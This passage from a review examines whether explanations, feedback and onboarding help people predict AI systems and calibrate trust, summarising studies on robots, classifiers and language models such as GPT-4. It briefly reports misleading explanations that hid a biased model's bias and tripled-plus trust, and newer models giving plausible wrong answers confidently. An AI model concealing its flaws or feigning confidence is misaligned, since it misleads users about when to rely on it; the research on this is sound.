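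Buçinca and colleagues also ran an in-person study in which participants described their thoughts while deciding, and found that thinking aloud may lead people to put in more effort than usual. Asking people to predict an AI could change their behaviour in the same way, so researchers who want to measure both prediction and ordinary reliance may need a separate group for each.

### How often prediction and trust moved together

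The table includes only comparisons where both outcomes are known. "No" means the researchers found no significant improvement or, for the medicine-bottle robot, that the average was no higher.

| Study | Comparison | Prediction improved | Trust improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | Simpler causal explanations with none | Yes | No |
| Edmonds and colleagues | Symbols, with or without forces, with none | Yes | Yes |
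| Edmonds and colleagues | Written summary with none | Yes | No |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Decision tree with text | Yes | No |
| Warren and colleagues | Counterfactual with causal explanations | No | Yes |

In three comparisons, prediction improved but trust did not. This was also the main result of the apartment experiments. These results are evidence against the claim that better prediction always produces a large increase in trust, but they don't rule out a small increase, or one that occurs only when people notice they can predict the system or when the system is good at its task.

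The comparison between counterfactual and causal explanations had the opposite result. If explanations can raise trust without improving prediction, then a rise in both in the other experiments does not show that better prediction caused the trust. The symbols may have helped people predict the robot and, separately, made it look impressive.

Misleading explanations alone can create unwarranted trust in a model. In an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, which Buçinca and colleagues describe, people trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

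Most of these experiments compared group averages for prediction and trust, without testing whether one caused the other. The averages for the medicine-bottle robot allow a crude check. Compared with no explanation, the two panels together improved prediction by 16.3 percentage points and raised trust by 10.9 points. If better prediction had caused all of that increase in trust, at a constant rate, the written summary's 11.2-point improvement in prediction should have raised trust by

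11.2 × (10.9 / 16.3) = 7.5 points

Trust was 1.6 points lower than without an explanation. The groups were too small for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the panels raised trust at least partly for reasons other than prediction.

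## Experiments in which people learn to predict without an explanation

An explanation can impress people as well as inform them, so if their trust changes, it is hard to tell why. Researchers can avoid this problem by letting people learn from examples and feedback, or by telling them which inputs the model handles well and badly, without explaining how it works. People often learn to predict a model's outputs this way, but in several of the experiments, researchers did not ask them how much they trusted the model.

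### Feedback on a model that answers questions about photographs

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared feedback with explanations as ways to help people predict their model, which answers questions about photographs. Each of their 280 online workers saw a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different photographs. For the first 50, some workers got feedback after each prediction. They saw either the model's answer or whether that answer was right, depending on which they had to predict. All the workers then made predictions for the other 50 photographs without feedback.

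| | Predicting whether the model is right | Predicting its exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always making the same guess | 58.29% | 31.43% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

For exact answers, the "same guess" is the model's most common answer to the worker's question. A worker who always guessed that answer would have scored 31.43%. Workers with feedback scored almost 20 points higher, so they must also have learned which photographs led to which answers. For example, they learned that the model answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime", and that it counts people from the rough layout of a scene.

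Other workers saw explanations, either bar charts of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves) or maps of the parts of the photograph and question that influenced its answer. None of these explanations significantly improved predictions, whether or not workers also had feedback. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

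*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations for a similar model. The explanations helped people anticipate failure when the model's answer was wrong. But an improvement in those cases alone could mean the explanations made people more suspicious of every answer, including the correct ones.

Examples don't always teach people much either. In the hotel-review experiment by Arora and colleagues, people without explanations practised on 20 reviews, with immediate feedback on their guesses and edits. On new reviews, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, they correctly predicted the simple word-weight model 53.1% of the time and a larger neural network 57.1% of the time.

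The photograph model's answers followed obvious patterns, such as "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the weather. The review models combined small clues from many words, and people are poor at spotting fake reviews, so their own judgement was little help. In Gagan Bansal's factory game, people similarly worked better with an AI whose errors followed a simple pattern.

Neither experiment measured trust. Much of what the workers learned about the photograph model was unflattering, so they may well have thought less of it as they got better at predicting it.

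### Watching a robot while playing a game

People's trust can also change in ways that they don't report. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), 60 people played Snake, a simple video game, while a small robot crossed a large picture map beside them. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain type of square, such as a comet on the map of space. They did this on three different maps, for about a minute each.

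The experimenter told half of the participants that the robot's program was meant to avoid those squares. Rosenthal and Carter call this an explanation, but it describes only what the robot should do, not how it chooses a path.

Snake has no pause button, so a player has to look away from a running game to check on the robot. She will glance at it less often if she expects it to behave well. If each glance takes one second, a player who looks every four seconds gives the robot a quarter of her time, and one who looks every six seconds gives it a sixth. Both might rate their trust as 5 out of 7, because the scale is coarse and neither has counted her glances. But the difference could still show up in how often they press keys and how often they crash.

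On the first two maps, participants who had heard about the robot's program pressed more keys and crashed less often than the others. By the third map, the groups were about the same on both measures. This change across maps was statistically significant for both key presses (p = 0.045) and crashes (p = 0.014), but the differences on individual maps were not. Rosenthal and Carter suggest that the information helped until everyone had seen enough of the robot to form their own expectations.

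The evidence for this is fairly weak. The information had no significant effect on play when averaged over all three maps. Everyone also saw the maps in the same order, so something about the last map may have made the difference fade.

The information had no significant overall effect on questionnaire ratings of trust or of the robot's predictability. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that questionnaires are not sensitive enough to detect subtle changes in trust. But their questionnaires did detect a larger change, a significant drop in trust after a run in which the robot entered a forbidden square. Key presses may also measure something narrower than trust, such as how often a player expects to need the button.

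The robot entered a forbidden square in two of each participant's three runs, so people who relaxed because of its program were relying on it without good reason. Their reliance caused no obvious harm, because participants in both groups reported the errors quickly and accurately.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) gave people a short onboarding session before they used an AI, to try to teach them which inputs it gets right and which it gets wrong. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could press a button to let the AI answer instead. The simulated AI was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the rest.

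Participants in the main group worked through nine teaching examples, each with four steps:

1. They answered the question or left it to the AI.
2. They saw the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. They saw two related examples, one on each side of the line between questions to leave to the AI and questions to answer themselves, along with words typical of the topic.
4. They wrote a rule for themselves, such as that the AI is good at questions about football.

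They then answered 15 new questions without feedback and without seeing the AI's answers, though they could look at their rules. A comparison group received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The table gives scores out of 100 for how closely the wording of an answer matched the correct answer.

| | No teaching | Teaching | Teaching, accurate rules | Teaching, inaccurate rules |
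|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 57.6 | 58.2 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Participants' own answers | 57.6 | 67.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Answers left to the AI | 57.8 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 48.9% | 55.2% | 53.3% | 58.9% |

Teaching made almost no difference to the overall score. People who were taught did better than the comparison group on questions they answered themselves, but worse on questions they left to the AI. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so a person who chose at random which questions to leave to it would score about 46.7% on those questions. Even people who had written accurate rules, and so knew which topics the AI was bad at, often let it answer questions on those topics. They scored only 53.4% on the questions they left to it, with a margin of error of 6.7 points.

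The comparison is not quite fair, because people without teaching could press the button whenever the AI's answer matched their own. Mozannar and colleagues mention this possibility. Doing this would raise the score for answers left to the AI and leave people to answer the harder questions themselves. However, a third group was taught differently and, like the main group, could not see the AI's answers. The third group scored 56.9 on their own answers, so the main group's 67.6 was probably a real improvement.

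Only 25 of the 50 people in the main group wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good only at musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. People with accurate rules scored 9 points higher overall, but this may be because they were more attentive.

### Rules that an algorithm writes

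Since half of the participants had drawn the wrong lessons, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had an algorithm find the rules. It starts with records of how people perform alone and when they choose to rely on the AI. It then looks for groups of similar inputs where a different habit would prevent the most errors, and a language model describes each group in words. The value of a rule for a group of inputs is

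gain = errors under people's present habits − errors if they follow the rule

Suppose that an AI looks for traffic lights in 100 foggy photographs and gets 90 right, while people alone get 60 right. If people follow the AI on a random half of the photographs, they get 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 right. A rule to follow it every time would prevent 15 errors. If they already follow it on 95% of the photographs, they get

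0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 60 = 88.5

right, and the same rule would prevent only 1.5 errors. Teaching people to predict an AI is therefore most useful where their present habits are wrong. The rule also depends on how good people are at the task. An AI that is right only 60% of the time is still worth following on photographs where its user is right 50% of the time.

In an experiment with noisy photographs of traffic lights, onboarding with these rules raised accuracy by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. But it had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Showing recommendations during that task without any onboarding made people less accurate. All the participants had information about how well people and the AI performed, so the experiments tested what the rules added to that information.

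### Warnings beside the difficult cases

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) measured both reliance and trust. Their 225 participants identified fake hotel reviews, types of landscape in satellite images, or species of birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer with short descriptions of the AI's behaviour, for example that it was 20% accurate for the type of review they were judging.

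Each participant judged 30 cases. The experimenters fixed the AI's answers in advance so that it was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, 2 of the 5 cases of one difficult type and 1 of the 5 cases of another. Descriptions appeared only beside the 10 difficult cases, so participants didn't have to remember them. The experiment therefore tests how people use such knowledge more than how well they learn it.

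The clearest benefit was with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People could tell them apart fairly well alone, but did worse when they saw the AI's answers. People who also saw the descriptions did better than those who saw only the answers, apparently because they stopped following the AI on the birds it got wrong.

The descriptions didn't improve accuracy on the difficult hotel reviews, although people could have done better by reversing the AI's answers, as with the loan applicants. Reversing all 10 answers would have got 7 right, compared with 3 for accepting them all. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know what to do with the warning. Like the people who ignored their own accurate rules about Wikipedia topics, they could foresee that the AI would probably fail but didn't use that prediction.

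Cabrera and colleagues also report that descriptions made people rely more on the AI for ordinary cases, where they saw no warning. A user may reasonably take the absence of a warning as a good sign. Judging from the midpoints of the paper's confidence intervals, people with descriptions were about 7 percentage points more accurate on ordinary reviews than people who saw only the AI's answers, and about 1 point more accurate on ordinary satellite images. But the only significant differences on ordinary cases were in comparisons with people who worked without an AI, so this effect is uncertain. For reviews and birds, descriptions also raised overall accuracy significantly only in comparison with having no AI.

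### Better-placed reliance with the same average trust

Cabrera and colleagues expected the descriptions to increase trust, but found no significant difference in trust, perceived helpfulness or willingness to use the AI again. With about 25 people in each group, they could reliably detect only large differences of around 0.8 standard deviations. Still, there is a good reason average trust might not change.

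For example, a hypothetical user might follow the AI on 80% of all cases without descriptions, but on 95% of ordinary cases and 50% of difficult ones with them. The table applies these rates to the 30 cases in the experiment, assuming that within each type she can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

| | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases on which she follows the AI (of 20) | 16 | 19 |
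| Difficult cases on which she follows the AI (of 10) | 8 | 5 |
| All cases on which she follows the AI (of 30) | 24 | 24 |
| Correct answers she follows (of 22) | 17.6 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers she overrides (of 8) | 1.6 | 3.6 |

She follows the AI exactly as often as before, but follows more of its correct answers and overrides more of its wrong ones. As in the loan example, a single question about overall trust might not reveal what she has learned.

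None of these experiments shows this whole pattern. The woodpecker results are evidence that people can learn to rely less on an AI where it fails, and the results for ordinary reviews are weak evidence that they rely on it more elsewhere. In the speed-dating experiments, feedback on outcomes raised average reliance but didn't consistently make people more accurate.

### Knowing why an aid might fail

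Information about an AI's errors can also raise trust in reliable and unreliable AIs alike. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with advice from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they knew why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

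People who know why an aid made a mistake may see the mistake as a limited problem instead of a sign of general incompetence. Signs of incompetence readily lowered trust in the dairy experiments. Knowing the cause helps when the aid is reliable, because a few mistakes are a poor reason to reject advice that is usually right, but it can also lead people to forgive a bad aid.

Suppose one aid is right on 90% of slides and another on 60%, and each is used by a different group of students. After seeing some errors, both groups rate their trust in their aid as 3 out of 7, and learning the reason for the errors raises both ratings to 5. The students with the better aid now have a more accurate opinion of it, but those with the worse aid may be relying on it too much. Both groups still trust their aids equally. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the increase is not warranted, because the aids'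 trustworthiness didn't cause it.

Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions identified the cases where people should be careful. Knowing why an aid makes errors helps in this way only if people can tell when the reason applies. A student who learns that an aid mistakes shadows for soldiers can look for shadows on each slide and ignore the aid when she finds them. If she learns only that it has trouble with unusual shapes, she can excuse its past mistakes but has little help deciding whether to trust it on the next slide.

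### Inputs unlike the examples

People who know a model only from its behaviour have to assume that new inputs resemble old ones. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* turns this into a formal model of what a user does:

- If the new input is similar enough to one or more teaching examples, she follows their lessons, giving more weight to the closest ones.
- If no example is similar enough, she falls back on whatever she believed before the teaching.

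A person learning from examples has to decide how far each lesson applies. Someone who learns that the AI is good at questions about musicians may wrongly extend this to all famous people, or fail to apply it to a singer who became a politician. She can't learn the limits of a lesson from the examples unless they include cases near those limits, which is why the teaching included contrasting pairs.

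The nine teaching examples covered nine of the 11 topics, so Mozannar and colleagues could also test people on topics they had not seen. When participants left questions to the AI, their score was 51.4 on familiar topics and 43.0 on new ones. The formal model would predict this difference, but there were few questions on new topics, and the difference was not significant.

A long record of success has the same limitation. If a model has a fixed 5.8% chance of being wrong on each case, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is still (1 − 0.058)^50, or about 5%. So a user who has seen 50 answers, all correct, can't confidently rule out an error rate of nearly 6%. This calculation also applies only to the kind of cases she has seen. The workers who got better at predicting the photograph model had each practised on a single question, and the experiment didn't show that they could predict its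 answers to another.

Real models may also have fewer clear patterns of error for people to learn. Mozannar and colleagues first analysed one of the best models for their Wikipedia questions and found only a few small areas where it consistently failed. This was part of the reason they used a simulated AI instead. People had trouble learning the simulated AI's errors even though each topic was entirely safe or unsafe.

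An explanation could in principle help people predict a model's outputs for new inputs. Suppose someone knows that the photograph model names the main colour in a scene, whatever object the question mentions. She can predict its answer about a soda can even if she has only seen it answer questions about umbrellas. She could guess the same rule from those examples, but they would also fit the rule that the model is bad at questions about umbrellas.

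## Studies of what people expect language models to answer

People who use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have to generalise further than the workers who each practised on one question about photographs. They rarely ask the same thing twice, so they have to judge from a model's past answers how it will handle something new. Most research on these judgements used models released between 2020 and 2024, which newer models have since surpassed. The findings about people may stay true for longer than those about the models.

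### Why language models are hard to anticipate

The apartment-price model predicted a price from at most eight numbers. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list its possible inputs or choose a few typical ones to practise on. A person who has used a chatbot to plan a holiday and correct a letter still has to guess how well it would check a contract.

Developers also configure many language models to choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Small changes in wording can change the answer too. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" and a correct one to "3913 + 92 =".

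Trying a model only once can therefore mislead people. *Beyond accuracy*, which shares its title with Gagan Bansal's factory-game paper, evaluated twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessments, running each three times. Several made no mistakes in the runs they completed but failed entirely in at least one other. Someone who tried one of these models once might have thought it excellent or useless, depending on the run.

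Language models also have different strengths from people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) mention that ChatGPT passed a business-school course but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Someone who had seen only the first result would probably not have predicted the second.

### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Their "human generalisation function" takes the first question and the model's answer, and gives a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer the second question correctly.

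In an online survey, participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers then used an algorithm to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 examples in total. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise pairs that changed people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, so people seem to generalise in fairly regular ways.

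Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more than right ones did. In BERT's predictions, which follow a pattern in the survey, the chance that a person's belief changes is 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a correct answer to an easy question about colours is unlikely to change what people expect of the model on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to.

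People can be wrong when they infer from one correct answer what else a model can do. People who saw a model solve an economics problem about saving and spending became more confident that it could do a sum with small numbers. Llama-2-70B, released in 2023, got the economics problem right but the sum wrong.

Vafa and colleagues show that a model can be better at every question and still serve its user worse. Suppose that one model can do arithmetic but no calculus. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. There are 100 questions of each type. The user of the first model sees that it can only do arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. The user of the second sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all the mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. She gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.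 If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 4, as in the earlier factory example, the first user scores 100 and the second scores

200 × 1 − 100 × 4 = −200

Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models from 2022 and 2023 by how well people's expectations, as predicted by BERT, matched the models' answers. GPT-4 matched best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, which represents a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on a model. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

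The evidence for this is weak. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score is close to the average chance of error that people would have predicted on the questions a model got wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca 7B, scored 0.392. People would therefore have given either model a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering questions it got wrong. The comparison used only 500 pairs of questions, so the gap between the models may be due to chance. At a threshold of 90%, GPT-4 still had the highest score. The results are better evidence that seeing one answer from any of these models gives people little idea where it will fail.

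More experience may not solve the problem. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. A single answer may be too little evidence to change a person's estimate, even if she believes that a model which is good at one thing tends to be good at others. This could explain why the finding seems to conflict with the survey, in which most answers did not change people's estimates.

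### Expecting an AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux have a more specific theory, which they call human projection, that people assume whatever is difficult for a person is also difficult for an AI. If so, seeing an AI fail at an easy problem should lower people's opinion of it a lot, because a person who failed at an easy problem would probably fail at nearly everything. Seeing it solve a hard problem should raise their opinion a lot.

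One study gave ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2022, 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Whether it solved a problem was not significantly related to how many people got that problem wrong.

Participants then predicted whether a randomly chosen person or ChatGPT would solve particular problems, and earned money for accurate predictions. They expected both to do worse on problems that people find harder, but the effect was about half as strong for ChatGPT (a coefficient of −0.32, compared with −0.65 for a person). After seeing one result, participants lowered their estimates more if ChatGPT had failed on an easy problem, and raised them more if it had solved a hard one.

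A further experiment tested whether people could learn that the assumption was wrong. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The problems had two colours. People solved 78% of the blue ones and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each colour. The expected numbers of correct answers were

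people for blue, AI for green: 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4

AI for everything: 6.6 + 6.6 = 13.2

people for everything: 7.8 + 2.3 = 10.1

Half of the participants saw an AI that had a name and seemed to type out its answers. The other half saw it described as a "black box", with no human features. In the first group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the second. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that a humanlike appearance leads people to judge an AI by human standards, and so to misjudge what it can do.

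Both differences were statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 60 people. Giving the AI everything reduced the number of correct answers by only 1.2 out of 20, so participants had little reason to think hard about what to give it. People may also have chosen the humanlike AI more often because they found it more appealing, whatever they believed about difficulty.

### Equally useless answers, different losses of trust

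Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment that measured trust. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData, answers questions about pregnancy and young children. It sometimes misinterprets a parent's question and answers a different one. The researchers wanted to know whether people forgive such a mistake more easily when it is one that a person might make.

They illustrate the idea with a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. One wrong answer explains whether to install the seat in the front or back of the car. Another recommends a brand of baby food. Neither helps the parent, but the first is a more natural misunderstanding.

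The experiment used real conversations in matched pairs. The two parents in each pair asked the same question in different words. Other parents had rated the two answers as equally useless, but one as much less reasonable. Of 905 current or expectant parents, 451 saw the more reasonable mistakes and 454 saw the less reasonable ones. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry, where the researchers recorded their predictions, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and estimated the chatbot's performance as a percentage. At the end, they could choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles.

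Both groups lost trust, but the drop was 75% larger among people who saw the less reasonable mistakes. In that group, 39% chose the chatbot link, compared with 49% of the other group (p = 0.005). They were also less likely to use the chatbot afterwards (1.3% compared with 3.3%), although those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

This fits Lee and See's idea that events that violate expectations reduce trust. The answers were equally useful in both groups, so usefulness can't explain the difference. But participants may have cared about strangeness only as a sign of incompetence, much as the viewers in *I See What You Did There* thought a robot less competent when they couldn't see its reasons. An assistant that answers a question about car seats by talking about baby food has understood less of the question, and parents might reasonably expect it to do worse on other questions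 too. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this inference is misleading for Dewey, because most of its answers are very useful. But the participants saw only its failures and had little way of knowing that its other answers were better.

This experiment shows that strange mistakes reduce trust more than ordinary ones do. Because nobody in it learned to predict the chatbot, it doesn't show whether people would have kept their trust if they had known in advance that strange mistakes occur.

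### Whether errors fall where people expect them

Assuming that an AI finds the same things hard that people do would be a good strategy if it were usually true. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming cities, answering science questions and rearranging information. The researchers used people's expectations, collected in a separate study, to help give each item a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which represents how often an average person would be expected to fail it.

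All the models did worse as difficulty rose, so people's expectations were partly right. This seems to contradict the result for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics, but the tasks in Zhou's study covered a much wider range of difficulty, including sums with numbers of one to 100 digits. A model can do better on short sums than on very long ones even if its mistakes on school problems are unrelated to what pupils find hard.

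The models made mistakes even on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty, after adjusting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it came close to perfect only on easy science questions. A user who checked only the answers to hard questions would therefore have missed many mistakes.

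In another part of the study, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct, and they often missed errors on difficult questions. Older models had often avoided answering, but the newer ones, which developers had made larger and trained to follow instructions, more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

Zhou and colleagues call the newer models less reliable, although those models gave more correct answers. They use "reliable" to mean that errors follow a pattern people can understand and plan around, which is closer to predictability than to accuracy. The earliest models failed at simple addition so predictably that nobody trusted them with it. As later models improved, people had more reason to rely on them but found it harder to tell when they shouldn't.

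These findings describe models that are now at least three years old. In a later document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from 2024 models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the problem still existed then, but not how common it was, because the researchers selected them.

### How sure the model is and how sure people are

A user could spot mistakes if she knew how confident the model was in each answer. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers can partly indicate which answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users.

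The paper describes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 50%, but explains both in the same assured tone. A user might be 85% sure of the first and 80% sure of the second. She is slightly too doubtful about the first and far too sure of the second, and she can barely tell which is more likely to be wrong.

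Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers adjusted the wording of explanations to match the model's confidence. Phrases such as "I am not sure" can apparently help people judge which answers to trust without teaching them how the model works. A confidently wrong model would still mislead them, since the wording can only be as informative as the probabilities behind it.

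### Predicting GPT-4 from its own explanations

Unlike the other models discussed so far, a language model can write an explanation of its own answer. The explanation may not describe how the model reached it, but it could still help people predict the model's next answer. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with GPT-4, a model from 2023, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

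Hong and Roth's method is a form of counterfactual simulation that builds on *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, whose test always included the explanation. That test can measure how well an explanation's implications match a model's later answers, but not how well people would have predicted those answers without the explanation. Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to text-generation tasks. Hong and Roth returned to yes-or-no questions and added a first phase without explanations, like the one Hase and Bansal used.

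The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. In the first phase, they saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. For example, one question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if they were modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, then had to guess yes or no. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

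Hong and Roth created the follow-up questions in seven ways, with 100 predictions for each in each phase.

| How the follow-up differed from the first question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a new question | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a new question | 46% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3 wrote a new question | 58% | 58% |
| It changed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
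| It added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| It replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| It changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions are independent, each of the two overall figures has a standard error of

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700) ≈ 0.018

and the difference between them has one of about 0.026. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 7. The predictions are not fully independent, because each person made many of them, so this range is only approximate. The figures for single types of question are much less certain, with standard errors of around 4 to 5 points each.

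Meanwhile, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, an increase of more than a quarter of the scale and far too large to be due to chance. The explanations made GPT-4 seem much more predictable, but its actual predictability rose slightly or not at all. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, since the phase with explanations always came second.

Hong and Roth are more positive. They conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model and describe "measurable accuracy gains", although they call the gains modest and uneven and acknowledge that the sample was small. Accuracy fell only on questions by GPT-3.5, which slightly favours their reading. But an improvement this small would have little practical value even if it were real, particularly if it came with a large increase in confidence.

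The participants' comments suggest that explanations help when they give a rule that applies to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives school lunches only to eligible students, and a participant could apply this rule to the follow-up. In another case, the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not address, and the participant was unsure. Explanations could also mislead. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one person assumed that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

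The study did not measure trust. If trust depends on how predictable people think a model is, explanations like these could increase trust without making people better at predicting the model. The alcohol app's counterfactual explanations had a similar effect compared with its causal ones.

### Why simulated users can't replace people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model to simulate the user. Hong and Roth did this too, and their simulated users seemed to benefit far more from explanations than people did. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1.

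The two kinds of score are not comparable, however. People always had to guess, but a simulated user could decline, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong prediction. For example, GPT-4.1 used one set of GPT-4's explanations to predict answers to questions that GPT-4 had written. The explanations raised its score from 62.2% to 80.7%, but also raised the share of questions on which it guessed from 74.5% to 91.0%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its expected scores would have been

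without explanations: 62.2 + 0.5 × 25.5 ≈ 75.0%

with explanations: 80.7 + 0.5 × 9.0 = 85.2%

The gain falls from 18.5 points to about 10. People's accuracy on a smaller sample of the same type of question rose from 46% to 47%. The language models that wrote the follow-up questions were told to write ones whose answers they could confidently guess, so these questions may suit a simulated user better than a person. On the questions both attempted, GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

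Simulated users can also make explanations look less useful than they are. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues used language models to compare explanations at scale, but warned that such tests "do not replace studies with real humans". A September 2026 follow-up by Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that the problem was more serious. They had four language models, including Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, predict the outputs of programs that classify text, such as one that sorted film reviews into positive and negative.

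Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers chose items of which the classifier got half right, so always giving the correct answer would score 50%. Yet on several sets of texts, simulated users scored above 70% when they knew only the names of the categories and had seen no explanations or outputs. To reach 70%, a simulated user that gets all the correct cases must also match 40% of the classifier's errors:

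0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

A simulated user can predict a classifier's answers without knowing anything about the classifier if the two tend to make the same mistakes, but a person who makes different mistakes could not. Explanations added little to most simulated users' scores, and explicitly telling a simulated user to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues suggest that simulated users mostly solve the task themselves, but they note that this does not prove the explanations go unused, and that explanations helped more on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

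One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a simulated user has to learn what each label means. But an explanation can then score highly just by revealing the category name. Explanations that linked a label to a word such as "surgeon", with no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons, beat all the others the researchers tested.

These experiments used text classifiers, not chatbots, so the exact results may not carry over to studies like Hong and Roth's. Still, simulated users barely responded to explanations in one study and responded much more than people in the other, so researchers can't apply a fixed correction to simulated users' scores. A simulated user also loses nothing by following a wrong answer, so its responses can't show whether an explanation would change a person's trust.

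### Answers that contradict themselves

People can often notice that a chatbot is inconsistent without being able to predict its answers. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people looking for facts responded strongly to whether a language model's answers were consistent, but less to whether they were correct, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

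Consistency is easier to check than accuracy. Suppose a chatbot claims that one river is longer than another, but then gives lengths that show the opposite. A reader who knows nothing about rivers can still see that something is wrong. If the chatbot had instead invented lengths that supported its claim, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

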